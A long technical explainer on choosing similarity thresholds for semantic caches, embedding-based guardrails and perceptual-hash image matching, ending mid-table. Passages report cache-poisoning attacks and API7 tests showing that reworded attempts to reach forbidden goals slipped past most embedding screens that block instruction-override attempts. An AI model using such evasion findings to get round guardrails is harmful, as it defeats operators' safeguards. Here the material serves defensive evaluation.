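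The formula does not give the size of the loss for any particular model. The loss could be very small, because two different questions almost always get different embeddings, and a powerful enough program could in principle work out the questions from them. Most of the missing information would then be in the stored answer, which belongs to X but not to Z. For example, comparing two questions about the tallest mountain in the Alps could not reveal that the stored answer is the Matterhorn.

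Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained a classifier on pairs of embeddings and tested it on cache entries that an attacker had planted to spread wrong answers. When set to reject about 5% of valid matches, it rejected 61.5% of the planted ones. A stricter cosine threshold that rejected the same share of valid matches rejected only 24% of the planted ones, so the classifier extracted useful information from the embeddings that the cosine missed. Another classifier, which used measurements from their defence, Deletion Gain, and its accompanying check on the stored answer, rejected 96.7%. The gap between 61.5% and 96.7% may reflect information missing from the embeddings, or information that the first classifier failed to extract.

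There is evidence that errors with negation come from how embeddings are compared. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied models that match captions to images and found that adding "not" shifted a caption's embedding by 31% of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction. The embedding therefore records the negation, but the usual comparison with an image makes poor use of it. If an embedding lacks the information, the builder has to go back to the text or change the model. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) changes the model by training it on contrasting sentences.

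### How many groupings one embedding can support

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit of another kind, on how many different groups of documents a search can return. Take n documents, and require that for every possible group of k there is some query that scores each member at least 2γ higher than any document outside the group. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

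d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

The proof shows that the queries for any two groups must lie at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of such points fit in d dimensions. With a million documents and a score gap of 0.2, groups of 100 need at least 425 dimensions and groups of 1,000 need at least 3,296. A cache usually needs only the single best match (k = 1), for which the minimum is 6 dimensions, so the theorem is of little use in explaining a cache's errors. It matters more for searches that combine many conditions. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs tasks for which the required dimension of a single embedding grows exponentially, while a search with several embeddings per text avoids that growth.

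Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of people and what they like. Each query asks who likes a particular thing, and two people do. Current embedding models, with up to 4,096 dimensions, struggled to place even 20% of the right descriptions in their top 100 results. They also failed to solve a version with only 46 descriptions, although vectors fitted directly to its answers needed just 12 dimensions to solve it.

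A shortage of dimensions therefore cannot explain the failure on the small version. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites later studies that attribute it to problems in training and to relevant documents getting lost among the rest. *Latent Terms* (2026) describes LIMIT as a test in which irrelevant details crowd out the relevant one. This is dilution, since a description may list dozens of likes when the query concerns only one. BM25, an older method based on matching words, scored nearly perfectly on LIMIT. But its score on the small version fell by 89% when Weller and colleagues replaced the items with synonyms, so matching words helps against dilution but fails on paraphrases.

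### What reduced the bank's errors

The first test used an empty cache and a threshold of 0.7. The bank's team then ran three more experiments on the same queries and models. It tuned the threshold for each model. Next, it loaded the cache with the 100 original questions and 300 distractors, which are similar questions that need different answers. Finally, it kept very short, vague or misspelt queries out of the cache. The table gives InfoQ's figures, with the last column calculated from them.

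| Experiment | Queries answered wrongly, all seven models | Queries answered wrongly, instructor-large | Share of instructor-large's hits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.7, empty cache | 19.3% to 99.0% | 99.0% | 99% |
| Threshold tuned for each model | 13.4% to 27.2% | 14.1% | 22% |
| Cache loaded in advance | 5.8% to 18.3% | 5.8% | 7% |
| Poor queries kept out | 3.8% to 9.2% | 3.8% | 5% |

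Loading the cache helped because when the right question is missing, the nearest stored question is a wrong one and may still pass the threshold. With instructor-large, the filter cut wrong answers by a third and left the share of queries answered correctly almost unchanged, at about 74%.

InfoQ concludes that cache design matters more than the choice of model or threshold. The figures only partly support this, because instructor-large's biggest improvement came from raising its threshold from 0.7 to 0.93.

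This is one practitioner's report about one bank, and the test was easier than real use in one important way. Every test query reworded one of the 100 original questions, so in the last two experiments the cache always held a correct match. Real customers also ask questions that nobody has stored, and any cached answer to those is likely to be wrong. But the test was too harsh in counting "I need to stop something I did" as a rewording of the Zelle question, since that query mentions neither Zelle nor a payment.

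### Reference examples that match too much

Some stored items, called hubs, cause errors because they lie near an unusually large number of inputs. If 1,000 messages are compared with 100 stored examples, each example is the nearest one for 10 messages on average, and an example that is nearest for 150 is a hub. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) credits Radovanovic and colleagues with showing in 2010 that hubs occur in many kinds of data. Later researchers found them in text embeddings too.

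*GICDM* (2026) describes two measures of the problem. The first is how many times more often the most frequent 1% of items appear among other items' k nearest neighbours than the average item does. The second is the share of items that never appear there, called antihubs. In random data from a normal distribution, both rise with the number of dimensions. In a trigger, an antihub is a reference example that may never fire.

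Natural hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a central vector is the nearest neighbour of most other points, even with cosine similarity. This is harder to sustain in a larger collection. Real texts also cluster by topic, so hubs are more likely to dominate one topic than a whole store. *HypRAG* (2026) reports fewer hubs when a model places its embeddings in hyperbolic (curved) rather than ordinary space.

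An operator can look for hubs by counting how often each reference example is the nearest match in a sample of real traffic, and then reading the matches of the most frequent ones. A high count may only mean that a question is popular. Finding antihubs requires a large sample. HypRAG's search test has 6,980 queries and 100,000 passages. If each query returned ten passages, they could cover at most 69,800 of the passages, and at least 30% would look like antihubs even if the embeddings had no hubs.

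### Building a hard test set

Random pairs of inputs make a poor test because almost any embedding model can separate a question about Zelle from a soup recipe. The builder needs hard negatives, which look like a reference example but should not match it, and hard paraphrases, which look different but should match. Frias read the test suites of four software components that rely on cosine thresholds and found no case of two texts that shared wording but required different decisions.

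His own design varies the decision and the wording separately. For the stored question "How do I cancel a Zelle payment?", it would give four kinds of test input:

| | Shares most words | Shares few words |
|---|---|---|
| Should match | "How do I cancel my Zelle payment?" | "can i take back money i zelled to someone" |
| Should not match | "How do I confirm a Zelle payment?" | "what's the quickest way to send my sister cash" |

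All four kinds are necessary. When Frias kept only the reversals with similar wording and the paraphrases with different wording, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests, which made the models look worse than they were. With all four kinds, the same models scored between 0.44 and 0.82.

The builder can then change each important reference example in one small way at a time, by negating it, swapping a name, changing a number, weakening "must" to "should" or adding a condition such as "after hours". The hard paraphrases should include slang, spelling mistakes, the users' other languages and long messages that contain the request once. Ten pairs of each kind are a start, but even if all ten give correct results, the true error rate could still be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence), so the kinds where errors would do the most harm need hundreds of pairs.

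People should label each pair by whether the stored answer would serve the new input, without seeing the similarity score. Singh and colleagues' criteria cover the intent, the names, places, times and quantities, and whether the answer must be fresh or personal. They gave these criteria to a language model, which agreed with human labels on 99 of 100 borderline pairs. This suggests a model can do much of the labelling if people check a sample.

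Someone other than the builder should write part of the set. Frias tried to repair the drift guard by adding word overlap to its decision rule. After fitting the new rule on other texts, he found that it scored 0.75 on his own set of rewrites but 0.53, close to guessing, on the set written separately. (The score is the average of the accuracies on faithful and wrong rewrites.)

The test should run against a full store, because a trigger acts on the best match it finds, which may not be the one the tester intended. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* scored nine embedding models on isolated pairs and then with a filled cache. On pairs, models trained for caching scored 0.74 to 0.83 and general models scored 0.62 to 0.66. With the filled cache, the caching models scored 0.39 to 0.45 and the general models 0.35 to 0.38. The two scales differ (a perfect model would score 1 on the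 first and about 0.81 on the second), but the caching models' lead was clearly smaller in the realistic test. The test set also needs inputs that have no valid match in the store. The bank's last two experiments had no such inputs.

Real traffic can supply further cases. The operator can find wrong matches fairly easily by reading a sample of the hits. Missed matches are harder to find because the log of a miss does not show whether the store held a valid answer. The operator can find some of them by reading the pairs that scored just below the threshold. Distant paraphrases and diluted requests may score far lower, so to find those the operator has to take a random sample of misses and search the store by topic or keyword for an answer that would have served.

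## Choosing reference examples and setting the threshold

The builder can also use the labelled pairs that expose a trigger's errors to compare sets of reference examples, choose a threshold and estimate how many mistakes will remain. The builder should choose the reference examples before the threshold, because changing them changes the scores and the threshold then has to be set again.

### One example, several, an average or a classifier

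If the bank wants to block requests for other customers' personal details, comparing each message with a single forbidden request covers only one way of asking, and even a handful of examples may cover little. API7, a company whose AISIX gateway screens messages on their way to a language model, tested lists of four forbidden requests in September 2026. According to API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*, all five embedding models tested caught every close paraphrase of a listed request. Four of them caught only 13% to 40% of attempts to reach the same goal in unrelated words, and the fifth caught 73%. Each figure is based on just 15 attempts.

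The usual remedy is to store more examples and fire when the highest score reaches the threshold. The builder can then also see which example caused each match and remove any bad ones. Each added example brings its own false positives, which is a serious problem for very long lists, so the builder should add wordings that the trigger misses and leave out near copies of existing examples. Translations are often worth adding. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, forbidden messages in Chinese had a median score of 0.378 against API7's English list and 0.463 against its Chinese list. At the threshold of 0.43, the English list alone would have missed at least half of them.

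A centroid, the average of the examples' embeddings, replaces many comparisons with one. If every embedding has length 1, the cosine between an input x and the centroid c is

cos(x, c) = (average cosine between x and the examples) / |c|

Comparing inputs with the centroid of the reference examples works well when the examples lie close together. When they don't, an input can score high against the centroid without closely resembling any example. For instance, if two examples are at right angles, an input identical to one of them has a cosine of 1 with that example but only 0.71 with the centroid. An input halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each example and 1 with the centroid. A threshold of 0.8 on the centroid would therefore accept the halfway input and reject both examples.

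A trained classifier also uses examples that should not match. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total is high enough. For embeddings of length 1, the centroid rule does the same calculation, but its weights come only from the examples that should match. The classifier can give more weight to whatever separates the two groups.

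Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, compared a centroid with a classifier for a Japanese chatbot about export controls. They had 86 questions on the topic and trained the classifier on these and 86 others. They then put one to five export-control terms in front of off-topic questions and counted how many each filter still refused. With the embedding model bge-multilingual-gemma2 and five added terms, the centroid refused all 336 questions in the larger test set, while the classifier refused 51%.

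Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid is more robust, based on one of their five embedding models. With the other four, the classifier refused more questions than the centroid in 38 of 40 comparisons. For example, with multilingual-e5-large-instruct and five added terms, the classifier refused 68% of the larger set and the centroid refused 9%. The results don't settle which method is better. They also cover only refusals of off-topic questions, so a filter that refused everything would have scored 100%.

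For most builders, a sensible start is to store several reference examples and use an input's highest similarity to any of them as its score. This needs no training and can cover separate clusters of wordings. A classifier is worth considering once the builder has hundreds of labelled inputs from real traffic, both ones that should fire the trigger and ones that shouldn't. A centroid suits a narrow topic if the builder has checked that the examples' embeddings are close together.

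### From labelled pairs to a threshold

After choosing the reference examples, the builder scores every labelled input and plots one histogram for inputs that should match and another for inputs that should not. If there is a gap between the histograms, the threshold belongs in it. Usually they overlap, so the builder has to decide how many false matches and missed matches to accept.

The table gives invented figures for 10,000 queries to the bank's cache. For 4,000 of them the nearest stored answer is right, and for 6,000 it is wrong. Each right answer from the cache saves 2 cents on a call to the language model. The last two columns show the net savings if each wrong answer costs 20 cents or 50 cents.

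| Threshold | Right answers served | Wrong answers served | Net saving at 20 cents | Net saving at 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,400 | 30 | $22 | $13 |
| 0.90 | 2,400 | 120 | $24 | −$12 |
| 0.85 | 3,200 | 420 | −$20 | −$146 |
| 0.80 | 3,680 | 1,200 | −$166 | −$526 |

At 20 cents per wrong answer, 0.90 is the best of the four thresholds. At 50 cents, 0.90 loses money and 0.95 is best. The histograms don't include prices, so they aren't enough to choose a threshold.

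The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let p be the probability that a match is right, A the cost of a false positive and B the cost of a false negative. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and staying silent has an expected cost of pB. The trigger should therefore fire when

p ≥ A / (A + B)

If a false match costs 20 cents and a missed match costs 2 cents, the trigger should fire only when p, the probability that the input is a true match, is at least 91%. For a block list where missing a forbidden request is 50 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, a p of 2% is enough to fire. To estimate p at a given cosine similarity, the builder finds what share of labelled inputs near that score were true matches, after weighting matches and non-matches to reflect how often each occurs in real traffic.

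The cache example also assumes that the language model would have answered correctly. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, allow for its mistakes. Suppose that a fresh answer takes m steps and is right with probability a, that a stored answer takes one step and is right with probability r, and that a wrong answer costs as much as L steps. Reuse then pays if

r > a − (m − 1)/L

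If a model is right 90% of the time and needs three steps, and L = 40, a stored answer only needs to be right more than 85% of the time.

Many operators can't put a price on a wrong answer, but they can set an error budget, δ (delta), the largest share of queries they allow to get a wrong answer. In the example, a budget of 1% permits 100 wrong answers. A threshold of 0.90 produces 120, so the operator would look for a threshold between 0.90 and 0.95.

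The chosen threshold then needs a test on fresh pairs, because it will look better on the pairs used to choose it. All rewordings of a question should go into the same half of the data, or the test will contain near copies of those pairs. The fresh set must also be large. If 300 harmless inputs cause no false positives, the true rate is probably below 1% (at 95% confidence), but showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs with no false positives. API7 set its thresholds to refuse at most 2 of 40 harmless messages, or 5%. Even on fresh messages, 2 refusals in 40 would be compatible with a true rate of about 15%.

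### Why a threshold does not carry over

Product documentation gives very different thresholds for similar tasks. The API7 figures in this table are examples from API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, which warns that 0.47 "is not a recommended production value". API7 provides no default threshold.

| Documentation | Job | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSO2 | Allow lists and block lists | 0.65 | Default for every embedding provider |
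| API7 | Block attempts to override a model's instructions | 0.47 | Example |
| API7 | Allow customer-support topics | 0.3 | Example |

Both API7 examples and WSO2's sample configuration use OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, so the embedding model can't explain all of the differences. In API7's tests of its allow list, genuine support requests scored between 0.309 and 0.574. WSO2's default threshold of 0.65 would have refused all of them, but WSO2 advises operators to adjust it after observing real requests.

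API7's threshold of 0.3 leaves little room for error. The lowest-scoring support request, the question about an order's status, scored 0.309, while no off-topic request scored above 0.180. A threshold of 0.25 would have separated the same messages more evenly, sitting 0.059 below the lowest support score and 0.070 above the highest off-topic score. API7 also suggests testing short replies such as "ok, thanks", which an allow list may block because they resemble no listed topic.

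Changing the embedding model shifts the whole scale of similarity scores. API7 used five models to score the same set of English messages: 75 forbidden, 25 harmless on related topics and 15 unrelated. The last column gives the lowest threshold that refused at most 5% of the harmless messages.

| Embedding model | Highest unrelated score | Highest harmless related score | Median forbidden score | Threshold |
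|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.198 | 0.462 | 0.487 | 0.43 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.228 | 0.498 | 0.448 | 0.47 |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.459 | 0.657 | 0.664 | 0.63 |
| bge-m3 | 0.480 | 0.629 | 0.600 | 0.61 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.542 | 0.676 | 0.731 | 0.67 |

A threshold of 0.55 would refuse none of the harmless messages with text-embedding-3-large but 55% of them with gemini-embedding-001. An operator who upgrades the embedding model without changing the threshold may therefore start blocking ordinary customers.

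A better model can reduce the overlap between the scores of forbidden and harmless messages, as well as shift the scale. With gemini-embedding-001, 12% of forbidden messages scored at or below the highest-scoring harmless one, compared with 44% to 57% for the other four models. The test set was small and API7 wrote the messages, so another set might rank the models differently. The large differences in scale are much less likely to disappear.

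### How rare the targets are

A trigger with low error rates can still be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose a filter receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is a true target. It catches 95% of the targets and fires on 1% of the other requests.

| | Requests | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True targets | 1,000 | 950 |
| Other requests | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

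Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or 8.7%, are correct. If staff spend a minute on each alarm, they will spend about 182 hours in total, including 166 on harmless requests. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095%.

A balanced test set hides this problem. If half of the test inputs were targets, 99% of the same filter's alarms would be right. Builders can still measure the two error rates on a balanced set, but to predict how many alarms will be right, they must combine those rates with the share of targets in real traffic.

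For caches, the lower bound from Zhang, Liu and colleagues gives a quick check on the hit rate. If the store holds a valid answer for 10% of queries and the cache serves 15%, at least 1 − 10/15, or a third, of its hits are wrong. In terms of all queries, that is at least 5%. An operator with an error budget δ can turn the bound around:

highest permissible hit rate = share of queries with a valid hit + δ

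If 10% of queries are reusable and the budget for wrong hits is 1% of all queries, a hit rate above 11% proves that the cache has exceeded its budget. A lower hit rate doesn't prove that the cache is within budget, since a cache that serves 8% of queries could be wrong every time. The operator can estimate the reusable share by extending the search for missed matches to a random sample of all queries.

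### Watching the trigger in use

API7 advises operators to run a new filter in monitor mode first, which records scores without blocking anything. For each request and each list of examples, its gateway logs the score that came closest to causing a block, along with the threshold, the embedding model and the number of the closest example. If the log contained only alarms, operators couldn't tell a threshold just above all the scores from a filter that isn't running, because neither produces alarms. In older versions of AISIX, a policy with an empty value in certain fields screened no traffic while the dashboard listed it as active.

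Even a well-chosen threshold can stop working well because of drift, which is a change in the inputs or in the right answers. For example, customers ask new questions when the bank introduces new products, and old answers become false when it changes its fees. The operator has to keep checking a sample of the trigger's decisions to notice such changes.

One simple method is to keep a score for each stored answer, raising it after a wrong use and lowering it after a right one, but never below zero. The operator withdraws the answer when its score reaches a limit. Zhou and colleagues show that giving right and wrong uses equal weight can make this method very slow to detect a rise in errors. Suppose a change in the facts raises an answer's error rate from 5% to 25%. If each checked use moves the score by one point, the score still tends to fall, on average by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points per checked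 use.

The best weights come from comparing how likely each outcome is before and after the change. A wrong use is five times as likely after it, and a right use is 0.95/0.75 = 1.27 times as likely before it. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.61 and 0.24, so a wrong use should count about seven times as much as a right one. If each wrong use adds 7 to the score and each right use subtracts 1, the score falls by an average of 0.6 per use before the change and rises by an average of 1.0 after it.

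In theory, these weights detect the change in 41 uses, 5.7 times faster than equal weights, with one false alarm in about 160,000 uses. Zhou and colleagues also tested them on stored solutions to multi-step questions after editing the facts behind the questions. At the end, about half of 156 outdated solutions were still in use under rules based on equal votes, compared with 2% under rules with weights fitted to each solution. Both kinds of rule used outcomes that a program had checked against the true answers, and a bank's cache wouldn't normally have such checked outcomes.

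### Calibrating once for an error budget

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. The operator takes n labelled queries and counts k, the number that would receive a wrong stored answer at a given threshold. The lowest threshold to satisfy

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ δ

at that value and all higher ones keeps the expected share of wrong answers within the budget. With 5,000 labelled queries and a budget of 1%, k may be at most 49. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the next query being a bad one.

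The guarantee requires the labelled queries and later ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Traffic that changes over time breaks this condition. So does a growing cache, because a query's nearest stored question may change as new questions are added.

In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) replayed five streams of queries with error budgets of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, which gave 15 test cases. One method calibrated a threshold on the first 10% of each stream and then kept it. In a stream of 45,000 classification prompts sorted by class, later prompts were unlike the ones used for calibration, and the method overran its budget by up to 18 times. Fixed thresholds of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 overran it by up to 10.3, 8.0 and 5.2 times. The calibrated threshold had the worst overrun when the traffic changed,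 even though it was based on the budget and the fixed thresholds were not.

### A separate rule for each stored answer

Schroeder and colleagues introduced vCache in 2025 to keep a semantic cache within an error budget. It learns a separate rule for each stored question instead of using one threshold for the whole store. *MVR-cache* (Noshad, Zheng and Wu, 2026) explains how vCache works.

When a query arrives, vCache finds the nearest stored question and their similarity s. It then looks up what happened when earlier queries matched the same stored question. Each record contains a similarity score and a label for whether the language model's fresh answer agreed with the stored one. To these records, vCache fits a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1:

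P(stored answer is correct at similarity s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(s − t)))

Here t is the similarity at which the probability reaches one half, and g controls how steeply the curve rises. A question about the bank's opening hours might get a low t because many wordings need the same answer, while one about cancelling a Zelle payment might get a high t because many similar questions need different answers.

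A curve fitted to a few records may be far too optimistic. So vCache considers other curves that are reasonably consistent with the records and takes a pessimistic estimate, α (alpha), of the probability that the stored answer is correct. It then decides at random whether to explore, which means asking the language model instead of using the stored answer. The probability of exploring is

q = 1 − δ / (1 − α)

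or zero if this is negative. To see why, note that vCache serves the stored answer with probability 1 − q, and that answer is wrong with probability at most 1 − α. The product of the two is the risk of a wrong answer, and this choice of q makes it equal to δ.

| Pessimistic estimate α | Probability of exploring, with δ = 1% | Stored answer served |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 98% | 2% of the time |
| 0.95 | 80% | 20% of the time |
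| 0.98 | 50% | 50% of the time |
| 0.99 or more | 0% | Always |

Each exploration produces a fresh answer, and comparing it with the stored one gives a new label that improves the fitted curve. As labels accumulate, the pessimistic estimate moves closer to the curve, so vCache can reuse a reliable answer more often. The guarantee assumes that the true curve is logistic and that queries are drawn independently from a distribution that doesn't change.

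Cui and colleagues found that this caution leaves many valid answers unused. vCache never reused the answer to a stored question with fewer than four labels, and 33% to 64% of its decisions on three shuffled streams involved such a question. On those streams it used only 12% to 55% of its error budget. The sorted and mixed streams were harder, and in one of the 15 cases vCache's error reached 1.43 times the budget.

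Noshad and colleagues keep vCache's decision rule but change the similarity score. Their MVR-cache splits each prompt into segments and embeds each one separately. For every segment of one prompt, it finds the most similar segment of the other and averages those scores. It then does the same in the opposite direction and averages the two results. Suppose a customer writes "I was charged twice" and the stored question is "I was charged twice and my card is blocked". The customer's only segment has a perfect match, which gives 1. The stored question's segments might score 1 and 0.2, which average 0.6. The poorly matched segment about the blocked card therefore lowers the final score to 0.8.

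A small model learns where to split the prompts. Noshad and colleagues report up to 37% more cache hits than earlier methods under the same correctness guarantee. Cui and colleagues measured a smaller gain on search queries with a 1% budget. MVR-cache served 3.17% of the queries, and the vCache implementation in the same software served 3.01%.

### One budget for the whole stream

Cui and colleagues' own cache, Surplus, keeps the ordinary similarity score but changes how the cache uses its budget. If the language model confirms that a stored answer suits a new wording, Surplus can store that wording in the same cluster as the old one. The two then share their labels, so the new entry can start with some evidence.

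Surplus also treats the budget as a total. A 1% budget allows ten wrong answers in 1,000 queries. Suppose 400 of them have close matches with a 0.5% risk of error and 100 have looser matches with a 5% risk. Serving all 500 from the cache would produce about seven wrong answers, which is within the budget. vCache limits each query's risk of error to 1%, so even if it knew the risks exactly, it would serve only 20 of the looser matches. The drawback of pooling is that customers with looser matches get more than their share of the errors.

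Surplus sorts queries into 48 bins by estimated risk and serves the safest bins first. It opens riskier bins only while its estimate of total errors stays below the budget. Each query sent to the language model supplies another label, so the estimates adjust as the traffic changes.

Surplus also audits a random share of the queries it would have answered with a stored answer by sending them to the language model instead. If it audits 5% of them, each wrong stored answer found this way represents 0.95/0.05 = 19 that customers received. Surplus keeps a running comparison of the estimated errors with the budget earned so far, and closes bins if the errors exceed the budget. Unlike conformal calibration, the audit gives an estimate that is correct on average whatever order the queries arrive in.

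The table gives the results for the main methods in the 15 cases. A worst error above 1 means the method exceeded its budget.

| Method | Cases within budget | Worst error as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.97 | 9 | 10.3 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.98 | 9 | 8.0 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.99 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Threshold calibrated once | 12 | 18.0 |
| vCache | 14 | 1.43 |
| Surplus | 15 | 0.84 |

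On the three shuffled streams, Surplus served 40% more hits than vCache. On the sorted stream with a 1% budget, however, vCache answered 38.9% of queries from the cache and Surplus answered 36.4%, and both stayed within the budget.

Surplus still met the budget on the streams that drifted without either the labels from ordinary misses or the ledger, but exceeded it by 23% with both removed. This supports checking errors continuously, although the evidence comes from Surplus's own evaluation and needs an independent test. The evaluation's labels for search queries were also looser than human reviewers' judgements, so the true error rate on that stream may be higher than reported.

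### What counts as an error

Zhou and colleagues raise a more basic objection to vCache, which labels a stored answer correct if it agrees with a fresh answer from the language model. Its budget therefore limits disagreement with the model, and a stored answer that repeats the model's mistake counts as correct. When they compared the hits from their own version of vCache with the true answers, 62% to 92% were wrong.

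That figure is a poor guide to vCache's error rate in a typical service. The five language models in the experiment had at most 8 billion parameters and had to answer multi-step questions about an edited database. Without any cache, they were wrong 62% to 92% of the time. The cache mostly repeated these errors and added few of its own. With Qwen3-8B, the most accurate of the five, accuracy was 37.9% without a cache and 37.7% with vCache, which answered 12% of the queries. Zhou and colleagues also wrote their own implementation and used a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, whereas vCache's designers had used larger ones.

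The objection still holds, and it applies to Surplus when its labels come from the same comparison. If a model is right 95% of the time, setting the disagreement budget δ to 1% allows up to about 6% of customers to get a wrong answer, so an operator can't use that setting to guarantee 99% correct answers.

The same experiment partly supports vCache's use of a pessimistic estimate. When Zhou and colleagues replaced that estimate with the fitted curve, the share of queries answered from the cache rose to about 85%, but accuracy with Qwen3-8B fell to 30.9%. When they kept the pessimistic estimate and labelled a sample of queries with the true answers, the cache served only about 3% of queries. Setting a limit on true errors requires people or a reliable program to check answers, and until enough have been checked, a cache that uses the pessimistic estimate will send nearly every query to the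 model.

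## Matching known images against very large lists

A service that looks for known illegal pictures may have to compare every upload with a million or more of them, while a bank's cache compares each question with at most a few thousand others. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) describe in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* how organisations such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) collect perceptual hashes of these pictures and share the hashes with online platforms, which can then look for the pictures without holding them. A longer list makes false matches more likely, and a false match may put an innocent person under suspicion.

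### How the codes are made

PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, reduces a picture to a 64 × 64 grid of brightness values, which removes colour and fine detail. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns, ranging from broad areas of light and dark to fine texture. PDQ keeps the strengths of 256 of the broader patterns and turns each into a bit, 1 if the strength is above the median and 0 if below. Saving the picture as a smaller file barely alters the broad patterns, so few bits change.

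PhotoDNA, which Microsoft released in 2009, is proprietary, but its general method is public. It converts an image to greyscale at a fixed size, divides it into a grid and records how brightness changes within each cell. The resulting hash is 144 numbers from 0 to 255, or 1,152 bits. More than 70 companies use PhotoDNA, according to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024).

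Apple's NeuralHash, from 2021, computes its hashes with a neural network. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the network from a Mac and described its steps. The network takes a colour picture of 360 × 360 pixels and computes an embedding of 128 numbers, which NeuralHash turns into 96 bits with Charikar's hyperplane rule. Apple trained the network to give nearby embeddings to altered copies of the same picture and distant embeddings to different pictures.

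PDQ usually treats two images as a match if their hashes differ by at most 31 bits. Programs that compare codes made of numbers typically use straight-line distance instead. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) define a rule that flags an upload if its distance to at least one entry on the list is no more than the threshold. Their false positive rate is the chance that an unrelated upload matches anything on the list, which can be far higher than the chance that it matches one particular entry.

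PDQ and PhotoDNA track an image's appearance rather than its meaning. A photograph and its brightened copy get nearly equal codes, while two photographs of the same dog on different days should get unrelated ones. Learned codes track meaning more closely because a network can respond to the dog wherever it is in the frame. For a list of known pictures, tracking appearance is mostly an advantage, since a new photograph of the same subject shouldn't match. But it also means matching can't detect an illegal picture that nobody has added to the list.

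### How the length of the list matters

Let p be the probability that an unrelated upload matches one particular entry. The upload misses that entry with probability 1 − p. If the comparisons are independent, it misses all N entries with probability (1 − p)^N, so

P(at least one false match) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the chance of a false match in each comparison is one in ten million (p = 10⁻⁷) and the list has 1,000,000 entries, about 9.5% of harmless uploads would match at least one entry. A service that receives ten million harmless uploads a day would wrongly match about 950,000 of them.

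| Entries on the list | False match per upload, p = 10⁻⁷ | False match per upload, p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 100,000,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

Real comparisons aren't independent, because an upload that resembles one entry may also resemble others like it. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) uses a simpler bound that doesn't require independence. The chance of at least one false match is at most N × p, where N is the number of entries and p is the average chance of a false match per entry. If an operator wants at most 1% of harmless uploads to match a list of ten million entries, a p of 10⁻⁹ or less is enough.

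The operator has to measure p, the chance that two unrelated pictures match, by testing real pictures, because it can't be worked out from the length of the code. If PDQ codes were random, two would fall within 31 bits of each other about once in 10³⁷ comparisons, and no list would be long enough for false matches to matter. But many pictures share a broad pattern, such as a bright sky above dark ground or a product on a white background, and their codes are closer than chance would make them.

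That test must be very large. Kazempourradi and colleagues set their thresholds by comparing 27,684 unrelated queries with 98,985 entries, about 2.7 billion comparisons in all. At a p of 10⁻⁹, these would produce only about three false matches, fewer than the five the researchers required before reporting a result. Even this test was too small to set a threshold for a list of ten million.

### How many altered copies the codes catch

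In October 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues published their benchmark of methods for finding a picture's record of origin after someone has stripped it from the file, which is the same task as matching known images. They took product photographs from an online marketplace, altered 2,000 listed ones in 35 ways and counted how often each method found the right original. They set each threshold for a p of 10⁻⁷. They left out PhotoDNA and NeuralHash because of their licensing.

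PDQ found 49.5% of the altered copies. DINOv2-B, a general image model and the best method that a company could freely use, found 65.0%. The winner of a 2021 copy-detection contest, which had trained on data restricted to non-commercial use, found the most, at 75.5%.

These percentages are averages over 35 kinds of edit, some of them severe, so they don't mean that PDQ misses half of ordinary re-uploads. After recompression, resizing or a change of brightness, PDQ ranked the right original first almost every time. It failed mainly on edits that changed the picture's layout, which is what its bits record.

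The rate of false matches was close to the formula's prediction. With 98,985 entries and a p of 10⁻⁷, N × p is 0.99%. In a separate set of unrelated pictures, PDQ wrongly matched 267 of 26,820 queries, or 1.0%.

The benchmark also included hard negatives, which were other photographs of listed products. Some turned out to be recoloured or otherwise reworked versions of the listed photograph, and the researchers counted these separately. The table compares PDQ with a smaller version of DINOv2 and with SSCD, a model trained to detect copies.

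| Method | Altered copies found | Other photographs of a listed product wrongly matched | Reworked versions of the listed photograph matched |
|---|---|---|---|
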